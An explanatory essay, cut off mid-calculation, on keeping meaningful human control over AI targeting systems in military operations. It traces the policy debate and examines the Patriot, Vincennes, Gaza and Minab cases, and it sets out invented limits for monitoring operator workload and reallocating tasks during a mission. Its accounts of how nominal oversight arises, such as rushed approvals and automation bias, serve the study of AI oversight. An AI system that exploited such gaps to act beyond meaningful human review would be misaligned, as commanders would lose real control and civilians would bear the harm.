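# Monitoring human control in real time and moving tasks between people and AI in military operations

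## What human control means, and why it has to be watched during an operation

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help find, select and attack targets. Some AI systems are weapons that select and strike targets on their own once a person has activated them. Others are decision-support systems, which recommend a target or an action and leave the formal decision to a person. Armed forces that use either kind generally promise that people will stay in control. These people include at least the commander who orders the system's use and the operator who directs or supervises it during the mission.

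Whether those people are in control can change within minutes, for example when traffic fills an empty road, a radio link weakens, or the software starts to report more information than one person can read. Monitoring human control in real time means measuring, during the operation, whether the conditions for control still hold. If they don't, one possible response is dynamic task allocation, which means reassigning tasks between the person and the machine during the mission. Both ideas depend on knowing what control consists of, which governments have argued about since 2013.

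### Where the phrase came from

The usual term, "meaningful human control", began as a response to a British government promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier his ministry had written, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that this step would be legal if the system properly weighed the principles of the law of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons, set the two statements side by side. The group pointed out that humans would set some parameters for any weapon anyone envisages, so a loose enough reading of "human control" rules nothing out. It asked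 for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it defined as adequate information for the operator and the planners, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the group's papers with moving human control to the centre of the debate.

In a later paper for a UN meeting of experts, Article 36 (2016) based its case for "meaningful" human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore required, and it must be substantive, which is the threshold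 "meaningful" marks. The group acknowledged that the word was a placeholder, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what control requires. It preferred "meaningful" as more general and less bureaucratic.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were soon repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", so that some took it to mean control over a weapon system and others control over its critical functions. The first does not guarantee the second, because an army may control a weapon tightly, with good testing and strict rules on who may launch it, and still have little say over what it hits in a particular attack.

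Diplomats took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list five adjectives and nine nouns in use in the debate. The experts' draft of December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom among the supporters of that term. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have liked it to include "meaningful". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". By September the text had "control and human judgment", in which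 "human" no longer describes "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted this one because, it said, the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Some of the dispute comes from honest doubt among several states that such an ambiguous term can work as law, but much of it concerns obligations. Varella notes that some delegations object that human control appears nowhere in the existing law of war, so writing it into a new text might create a duty. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The argument will go on for a while. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's members agreed in November 2026 to two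 more years of drafting and left open whether the result will be binding.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) says that "the characterization is more important than the specific term", which may be the most useful remark in the dispute for anyone who has to run a mission.

### What the NATO description asks for

HFM-330, a NATO research group, studied human control of AI-based systems for four years and wrote a working description of it to give its research a common basis. According to Boardman and McNeish, the description says people have control when they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to produce an effect they want or prevent one they don't, immediately or later. The description has no legal force, but it is useful because each part refers to something a person could check.

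An invented mission illustrates what the checking would involve. One operator supervises three small reconnaissance drones over a stretch of road. Software flags vehicles that look like rocket launchers, and the operator confirms or rejects each flag. The commander has authorised an artillery battery to fire on confirmed launchers inside a marked area for the next two hours.

For a choice to be "informed", Article 36 wanted the user to have accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. In the illustrative mission, the operator would need to know what the commander wants hit and wants spared, that the software tends to mistake crane lorries for launchers, and that a market opens beside the road at noon. An operator who has an excellent image but doesn't know about the crane lorries is hardly making an informed choice. The UN drafting now gives less help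 on this point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complains that the experts' final text dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are roughly the properties that let an operator know what the machine is doing.

"In sufficient time" means that the operator can notice a flag, understand it, decide, and get an instruction through before it is too late to change the effect. Without that time, the operator does not have control. The time needed and the time available can both change during an operation. A tired operator needs longer, and less time remains once a battery has laid its guns. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a difficult situation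 on the motorway and hands full control to the driver without warning. The driver is never in control, because there is no time to understand what is happening.

"Influence" means that the choice alters what happens. An operator who rejects a flag has no influence if the rejection never reaches the battery. "Influence" is the weakest word in the description because it sets no minimum, so even someone who can delay a strike by ten seconds influences it. Meeting the description also doesn't make a choice lawful, since a well-informed, timely and effective order can still be a crime. An earlier NATO team treated control as a matter of degree along six dimensions. That is probably the best way to read the working description too, as a scale on which someone still has to set the acceptable minimum.

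### The loop, and control exercised in advance

Soldiers and engineers often describe control as a loop. A person is in the loop when the system waits for a human decision before it continues. A person is on the loop when the system continues by itself while someone watches and can step in. This is also called supervisory control. A person is out of the loop when nobody can step in after the system is activated.

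Boardman and McNeish warn that the loop picture, though easy to grasp, is oversimplified. Terms like "in the loop" describe a person's place in the process, but not whether that person understands what is on the screen or has time to act on it. The operator in the illustrative mission is in the loop throughout but could still lose control of the strikes.

People can exercise control before or during the critical moment. Prior control means setting the limits, targets, areas or abort rules in advance. Real-time control happens while the critical decision is being made or carried out. Prior control can be real control. With a guided torpedo, van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO write, the crew makes the moral decision at launch and the torpedo only carries it out. They also give two harder examples, a naval mine that may explode when it recognises the acoustic signature of a certain kind of ship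 and an unmanned boat that may attack any contact it classifies as a threat. At some point in this progression, the machine stops carrying out a human decision and starts making its own, and the researchers concede that nobody can draw the boundary cleanly.

The trade between the two kinds of control is mostly one of information against time. An operator acting in real time can in principle use everything there is to know about the situation, provided it gets through, but may have seconds in which to think. A planner acting the day before has hours to deliberate and is working from a forecast. The forecast also ages. Article 36 argued that, for surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation always mean less predictability and so less control, because people and objects move in and out and because the commander's own intentions may change. (Surroundings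 do differ. A big patch of open sea can be easier to understand than a small patch of land.)

Real-time control is sometimes impossible because an enemy has jammed the link, a missile is approaching a ship too fast for anyone to be consulted, or there are more drones than people to watch them. Prior control may then be all that is left, and Boardman and McNeish point out that the planners must have allowed for the moral and legal contingencies in advance. Where both kinds of control are possible, the van Diggelen group recommends settling as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. That seems right as far as it goes, but the two are likely to fail together. The surprises that make a plan out of date, such as a crowd or a sudden rush of contacts, often also overwhelm the person who ought to be adjusting it.

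Human control is nominal when a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. Researchers call this person a "moral crumple zone" because they may absorb the blame for a system they could not steer, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed a draft UN passage that counted weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation" as autonomous weapons, so that a token button-press could not be used to avoid the rules. Nominal control is hard to detect from outside because it looks the same as real control, with the same person at the same screen and the same entries in the log.

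### Why a division of tasks goes out of date

These numbers, also invented, illustrate how an operator can move from one to the other. Suppose that steering the three drones and pointing their cameras takes the operator 30 seconds of every minute, and that properly checking one flagged vehicle takes 25 seconds. Soon after take-off, the software flags a vehicle every five minutes, so checking takes an average of 5 seconds a minute. The operator is busy for 35 seconds of every minute, so giving both jobs to one person works well.

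An hour later the road is busy and the software flags two vehicles a minute. Checking them takes 50 seconds and steering still takes 30, so the operator has 80 seconds of work to do each minute. An operator who keeps steering has only 15 seconds for each check, which needs 25. The rules haven't changed, the software works as it did in testing, and a person still confirms every target, but on these numbers human control has become largely nominal.

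With dynamic task allocation, an autopilot takes over the steering. The operator is back to 50 seconds of work a minute and can give each flag its full 25 seconds. When the road empties, the operator can resume steering. At three flags a minute, however, checking alone would take 75 seconds, so the commander would have to bring in a second operator or slow the mission down.

Military designers already accept the principle. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that the key to meaningful human control is a proper division of tasks that can change when circumstances demand it, with people making every moral decision and machines free to handle tasks such as locomotion. They would also bar any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. But steering a drone can influence such a decision, because where the drone points its camera affects what the operator sees before confirming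 a target. Read strictly, their rule might forbid the transfer that rescued the operator in the example.

During that hour the machine did not change and the operator hardly did, but the two were no longer suited to the road. Control in this sense is a relation between people, a machine and a situation, and a problem with any of the three can cause it to fail. Heijnen (2024) lists technical shortcomings, such as biased training data and poor interfaces, as well as people losing oversight or relying too much on the system, and an enemy learning to anticipate what the machine will do. Elands (2023) observes that a changing situation affects human performance as well as the AI's. For Article 36, even predictability is more fundamentally a matter of how the technology interacts with the place where it operates than a property of the machine.

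So inspecting the machine beforehand cannot show that control persists. Inspection still matters, and Boardman and McNeish list many measures, from legal review to crew training, that have to come first if control is to be possible at all. Trials with real crews, in enough different conditions, could establish that an operator who is also steering copes with one flag a minute and fails at two. But somebody still has to find out during the operation whether the software is flagging one vehicle a minute or two, over this road and with this operator.

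## How human control has failed in real operations

Four cases between 1988 and 2026 give some idea of what a monitor of human control would have to look for. In all four, people had the authority to hold fire or remove a target from a list, and they let the attack go ahead. No machine kept running after its operators tried to stop it. Only the Gaza case clearly involves modern AI. The two oldest cases concern automated air defence and are useful mainly because official inquiries examined them publicly and in detail.

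### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer sorts radar tracks into types of threat, and the crew can either keep the launch decision or let the system fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in eleven days. The better documented loss is a British Tornado, whose two crew members died on the night of 22 to 23 March 2003 while returning to their base in Kuwait.

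According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft automatically answer with a code, but got no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement.

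Everything the crew knew pointed the same way, and almost all of it was weak evidence. The programmed criteria were very broad, as The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. A friendly aircraft on its way down to land could fit them. The silence after the query had an innocent explanation too. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and a press report archived by the AI Incident Database adds that the power failure also disabled the cockpit light that should have warned the pilot. The crew might have learned more from headquarters, but FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications suite. (The word means here that the battery worked apart from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves.)

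The sources are less clear about how long the crew had. The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, while the archived press report places the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time". That is 960 miles an hour, plausible for a missile but hardly for an aircraft coming in to land. So part of the urgency came from classifying the track as a missile, which would have given the crew about a minute. A Tornado would have given them longer and posed no danger to them.

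The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is heading for their own radar, and the inquiry also found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had covered false alarms too little. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the failed identification equipment, the wide criteria, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

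American reviewers put more weight on operators' trust in the software. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley, the army psychologist who led the effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns, describes the causes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as a complex mix of human and machine failures. One of the human failures was that crews had practised drills far more than judgement.

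The crew on that first night had little warning, except that they had no second source against which to check the symbol. Their commanders soon had a much better warning. FlightGlobal reports that a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar on 25 March after the system targeted it, and that on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then it was known that a Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

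In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several well-known failures. They argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced the operator's role in specific decisions to fire, until under some conditions human control means very little. The Tornado shootdown fits that account well. However, this evidence can't show how often operators catch mistakes, because engagements that crews rightly call off rarely become case studies.

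### The USS Vincennes, 1988

Bode and Watts also describe an almost opposite failure. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which uses radar and computers to follow aircraft and guide missiles against them, had correctly tracked the airliner's movements.

The ship was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The captain fired about seven minutes later. In that time, crew members identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, partly because an operator associated a military identification code with it, and sent radio warnings that got no reply. An officer told the captain that it might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged the remark. Crew members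 then began to call out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis tapes show that it was climbing the whole time.

The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports to stress and to crew members who unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The design did little to help them, since the consoles showed altitude as a number and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had seven minutes to make a comparison that takes a few seconds, but they spent that time on the gunboats, the warnings and what they believed was a fighter.

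The sign of trouble was that what people were saying aloud contradicted what the ship's own computer was recording. This contradiction existed for perhaps the last minute or two, and nobody on board had the job of looking for it. If the captain had waited to make sure, he would have taken a risk that seemed very real in 1988. The year before, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, which had not fired back.

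### Target lists in Gaza

The Israeli army used AI in its targeting in Gaza before the present war and has used it heavily since October 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes two of its systems. Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions. Lavender looks for patterns of behaviour that may mark a person as a combatant. Both are decision-support systems, so a person has to approve each target.

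Most of what the public knows about that approval comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which rely on anonymous intelligence officers. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) sets out the main allegations. Automation increased target production "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", and reviewers became the bottleneck. One source compared the work to a factory and complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, to make sure the target was male. According to the same reporting, the officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, marking people who had a loose connection to armed groups or none.

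If those reports are accurate, officers had too little time and also checked the wrong thing. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer can get through the list in about five and a half hours. The officer will remove any women, but will approve a man whom the system has mistaken for a militant as readily as an actual militant. Spending more time on the same check would not catch these mistakes.

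The army denies this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

There is no doubt that the systems exist or that they sped up targeting. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, gave the figures of 50 targets a year and 100 a day himself in a 2023 interview. The 20-second reviews and the 10 per cent error rate are less certain, because they come from anonymous officers whose accounts the army disputes, and nobody has published the review logs that could settle it. The error rate can seem better established than it is because academics repeat it. For example, *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and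 Conradie, 2026) cites a law professor for the statement that only around 90 per cent of the targets were legitimate, which is probably the same 10 per cent figure repeated second-hand.

If the officers' accounts are true, their superiors could easily have seen signs that human control was failing by timing the approvals and counting the rejections. Reviewers could reject a name or ask for more time, but according to the sources, the unit did not reward them for doing either.

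### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the strike is said to have killed more than 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, and concluded that it had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. The US government has been less direct. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a military finding that a "targeting error" caused the strike, and in May the admiral in charge of the campaign told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American one.

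The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images showed their separation for years before the strike. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Amnesty International (2026) published an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, showing a wall between the school and the compound and people standing in front of the building.

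In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers say the compound had probably been on a target list that the US military built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new images. It is not known whether anyone did, and a reviewer who saw only the current image would have had little reason to ask for one.

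AI's role is still unclear. Senior officials cited in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, say the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify its top-priority targets, but that doesn't show that Maven proposed this one. Küsters and Conradie think it "increasingly certain" that Claude, a language model built into Maven, identified the school, but they cite a Substack post and a Guardian article with the headline "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blame human analysts who missed the changes or failed to enter them in the database. The Pentagon's investigation might show which account is right. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress were still asking for the findings, although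 lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent said the investigator had submitted a first version in April.

Whatever the software did, the case shows that a target can go through human review and still be based on information that is about ten years old.

### Does a shortage of time explain it?

Amoroso and colleagues explain in general terms how people lose control while keeping the formal right to decide. They distinguish time that is inherently short because of the threat from time that an organisation makes short by expecting people to keep up with the machine.

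Their example of an inherent shortage is nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically separate a missile's launch from its impact. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will leave leaders longer to think. The three scholars doubt it. Good average accuracy does not tell an officer whether this particular alarm is real, and the software can make errors that no person would make and may give no reasons that anyone can follow. Somebody therefore has to check the alarm, and the checking uses up time. If AI detected a launch four minutes sooner and officers needed five extra minutes to satisfy themselves that the detection was sound, they would end up a minute worse off. (The numbers are invented. Officers have to check alarms from older sensors too, so the argument depends on how much *extra* checking AI requires, which the chapter doesn't estimate.)

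Gaza is the paper's example of an induced shortage of time. A list of suspected militants doesn't require anyone to approve a name in 20 seconds, but reviewers speed up because the list grows faster than they can read it and commanders want the output. People in a hurry tend to accept what is in front of them, start from the machine's answer and stay near it, and copy their superiors. The result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under these conditions, reviewers can't be the safeguard against the system's mistakes that they were supposed to be.

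The account explains Gaza well, but it is based on the reporting from Gaza, so the other cases are a fairer test.

The Patriot case supports their main point, because the crew had no time to verify the computer's classification and accepted it. But it also blurs their distinction, because the deadline was real only if the missile was. A false alarm about a fast threat creates a false deadline, which discourages the checking that would expose the error. This seems to me the most worrying feature of the case, and it would apply equally to a nuclear warning.

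The crew of the Vincennes also had little time and jumped to the conclusion they expected. But they were not deferring to their computers, and would have done better to believe them. Training that only taught crews to be more sceptical of computers might have made this disaster more likely.

Minab is the case that least fits the theory that control fails for lack of time. If the usual procedure was followed, reviewers had a day or two, and the entry could have been corrected at any point over several years. Perhaps there were so many targets that reviewers had only moments for each, as the theory would predict, but no published evidence shows this. A shortage of time looks like one important cause of lost control among several.

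Anyone running an operation still needs to distinguish between the two kinds of shortage, because the remedies differ. In the illustrative drone mission, the autopilot could free up the time the operator had lost to a busy road. If the commander then demands twice as many confirmed launchers an hour, the autopilot can't free up any more time, so the commander has to withdraw the demand.

### What someone could have seen

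The cases contain four different failures, each with a sign that existed before the weapon struck.

| How control failed | Sign at the time | Why it looks clearer now |
|---|---|---|
| A crew acted on a classification it could not check (Patriot) | An alert with no second source: no identification reply and no full link to headquarters | Equipment fails often in war, and a real missile would not have replied either |
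| A crew's shared picture departed from the data (Vincennes) | Spoken reports of a descent while the recorded altitude rose | Investigators could replay the tapes; the crew had minutes and a gun battle |
| Review became too quick and too narrow to find errors (Gaza, as reported) | Seconds per approval, few rejections, a check of sex alone | A quick approval may be sound if analysts did the real work earlier, as the army maintains |
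| The information behind a target went out of date (Minab) | The age of the last proper check, set against newer images | A new wall matters enormously once one knows there is a school behind it, and many sites gain walls |

Hindsight distorts all four cases in another way, because they were studied only after they ended in disaster. Nobody seems to have counted how often a Patriot crew got no reply to a query, held fire, and watched a friendly aircraft land. Without such a count, we can't say how often the same sign would have been a false alarm, and a crew that stopped for every one might have lost its radar to a real missile.

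Some signs are also easier to detect than others. Detecting that the Vincennes crew had the altitude wrong required comparing their words with the data while the aircraft was still in the air. The time spent on each approval and the date of the last image are easier to monitor. A computer can log both, and a supervisor can see that either has passed a limit without knowing whether the target is a launcher or a school.

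## Writing down the conditions that must hold during the mission

A supervisor can notice that approvals have become too quick only if someone has already defined what counts as too quick. Laws and policies on military AI rarely set such limits. They require armed forces to preserve human judgement or control but leave the amount to whoever designs the weapon or plans the mission. Planners therefore have to set most of the limits themselves, though the rules give them a starting point.

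### The American directive

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. The central clause of the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate".

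Some of the other clauses come closer to conditions a person could check during a mission. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. The controls must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, show the system's status, and give trained operators a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon must be able to step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a kind of time limit, though without a number.

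Under the directive, three senior officials must also verify that a "monitoring regime" is in place before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. The regime is meant to detect changes in the environment, the incoming data and the way units use the weapon. The definition of failure is broad enough to include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications, which covers much of what went wrong with the Patriot and the Vincennes. But elsewhere in the directive the purpose of monitoring is to find out when a weapon needs more testing, and no clause requires anyone to check during a mission whether a particular operator is keeping up.

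Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text doesn't contain that phrase, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no further human input after activation. Some of these weapons don't need senior approval, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack by striking incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the approval in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on giving notice of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

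The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover surveillance drones whose software flags vehicles for an artillery battery. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators, so a lawyer could probably argue either way. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, and concludes that this would need a new definition. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the Pentagon also fields some weapons as semi-autonomous that are technically able to act autonomously and are held back only by policy. A change of orders could therefore alter the human role in such a weapon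 without any change to the machine.

The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask the secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so anyone planning a mission would need to check the clauses above against the current text.

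Writing conditions down does not ensure that people follow them. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The Senate draft and the UN talks

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to say more about what human judgement involves. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). That wording resembles a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported the same month in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure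 ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The draft then lists what a system needs:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or terminate
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The committee also wanted a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses might be the most useful part, because recording them would begin to show how often a crew encountered a warning sign and rightly held fire, a count that nobody seems to have for the Patriot.

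However, nearly everything on the list is equipment or paperwork. An operator could have a good screen, a working stop button, manual controls and a complete log, and still receive more targets than one person can examine. The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of judgement, which should presumably rule that out, but it doesn't limit the number of targets per operator. The Pentagon's testing office would also find it hard to set a limit. The draft makes that office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funds by two-thirds.

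A committee draft is an early stage of legislation, and it is unclear whether these clauses have survived into a final act. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that on 30 November officials set a target of October 2027 for a new unmanned systems command to start work. They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and noted that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress passed no legislation.

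The UN talks also leave the numbers open, since the experts' September wording, "control and human judgment", specifies no quantities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the November conference had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States had objected to the words "human control" in March. Russia has argued in past sessions that the existing law of war is enough and that states should choose their own methods of control. Whichever view prevails, armed forces will probably have to work out for themselves what control means for a given operator at a given time.

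### Turning six dimensions into limits

An earlier NATO team proposed six dimensions of control, which are a better starting point for writing these conditions than any of the legal texts. They are the person's freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Boardman and McNeish show how the later NATO group, HFM-330, drafted engineering requirements from them. For example, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

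The square brackets mark words that each project has to replace with a measurable criterion. In the same paper, a requirement is a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary. "Sufficient time" doesn't meet that standard until the project specifies a number.

The NATO group wrote its requirements for designers and acceptance tests, so they apply before the system is deployed. Boardman and McNeish leave reassessing control during an operation as an open problem, which they expect to be difficult but think is necessary. Filling in the brackets for one mission helps show why.

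In the illustrative mission, one operator now supervises four surveillance drones, all flying on autopilot. The commander has also lengthened the check of each flagged target from 25 seconds to 60 so that the operator can compare the live image with an older one, examine what is nearby and look for a second source that supports the flag. Steps like these might have helped at Minab and with the Tornado. The limits in the table are invented, and a real unit would have to derive its own from trials with its crews.

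| Dimension | Condition during the mission | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can confirm, reject or postpone any flag without asking permission | All three options work; silence never counts as a yes; no quota of confirmations |
| Ability to affect the system | A stop order reaches the battery, and the battery acknowledges it | Within 5 seconds, on a test message every 30 seconds |
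| Time | Checking leaves the operator some slack | Checks fill no more than 50% of any ten minutes |
| Understanding of the situation | The operator has current images and a current list of protected places | Images under 10 seconds old; list under 2 hours old |
| Understanding of the system | Each flag shows which sensor produced it, when, and any known fault in that sensor | No confirmation of a flag that lacks these |
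| Ability to predict | The drones and software are working in conditions that the trials covered | Daylight; cloud base above 600 metres; same software version as in the trials |

Some of these measures are much better than others. A computer can time the stop order and add up the minutes of checking with little ambiguity. For the two kinds of understanding, the table only shows that the right information was on the screen. Determining whether the operator understood it requires other instruments that measure the operator's state.

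Freedom of choice is hard to monitor for a different reason. A supervisor can easily confirm that the "reject" button works, but not that the operator feels free to use it. By their own account, the Gaza reviewers could reject names, but their unit judged them by the number of targets they produced. The table therefore rules out a quota. A supervisor could also watch the share of flags that the operator rejects, but an hour without a rejection may mean that the operator is afraid to reject flags or that the software is very good.

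The same share is a poor test of prediction because it depends on the traffic as well as the software. Suppose that one flag in five was false in trials, and that the operator has now rejected 9 of the last 20. If the flags were independent and the software still performed as it did in the trials, 9 or more rejections would occur in only about 1% of batches of 20. So something has changed, but it may only be the traffic. When no launchers are on the road, every flag is false, however well the software is working. The table therefore relies on the operating limits, which are the conditions (such as weather and light) in which the system has been shown to behave acceptably. If fog takes the mission outside those limits, the operator can no longer use the trials to predict how the system will behave, whatever share of recent flags was rejected.

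The NATO draft also requires that, when a system will act for a while outside human supervision, the person has an accurate enough picture of the likely future situation during that time. Planners could easily miss this. If a drone will lose its link for fifteen minutes at 11:50, the operator has to know that the market opens at noon, which an image from three seconds ago wouldn't show.

Each of the six conditions has to hold on its own. Averaging their scores would be a mistake, because a high score for understanding can't make up for a dead link to the battery.

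The conditions also conflict with each other. The longer check gives the operator a better understanding of the situation but takes more than twice as long. A commander who adds another source of information to improve one condition may well violate another.

### How the operator runs out of time

The share of the operator's time that checking requires is the length of a proper check divided by the average interval between flags. Early in the illustrative mission, the software flags a vehicle every 4 minutes, so 60-second checks take up 25% of the operator's time and the arrangement works comfortably.

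Later the road fills up and a flag arrives every 45 seconds. Each flag takes 60 seconds to check, so the 80 flags the software produces in an hour need 80 minutes of checking, which is 133% of the time available.

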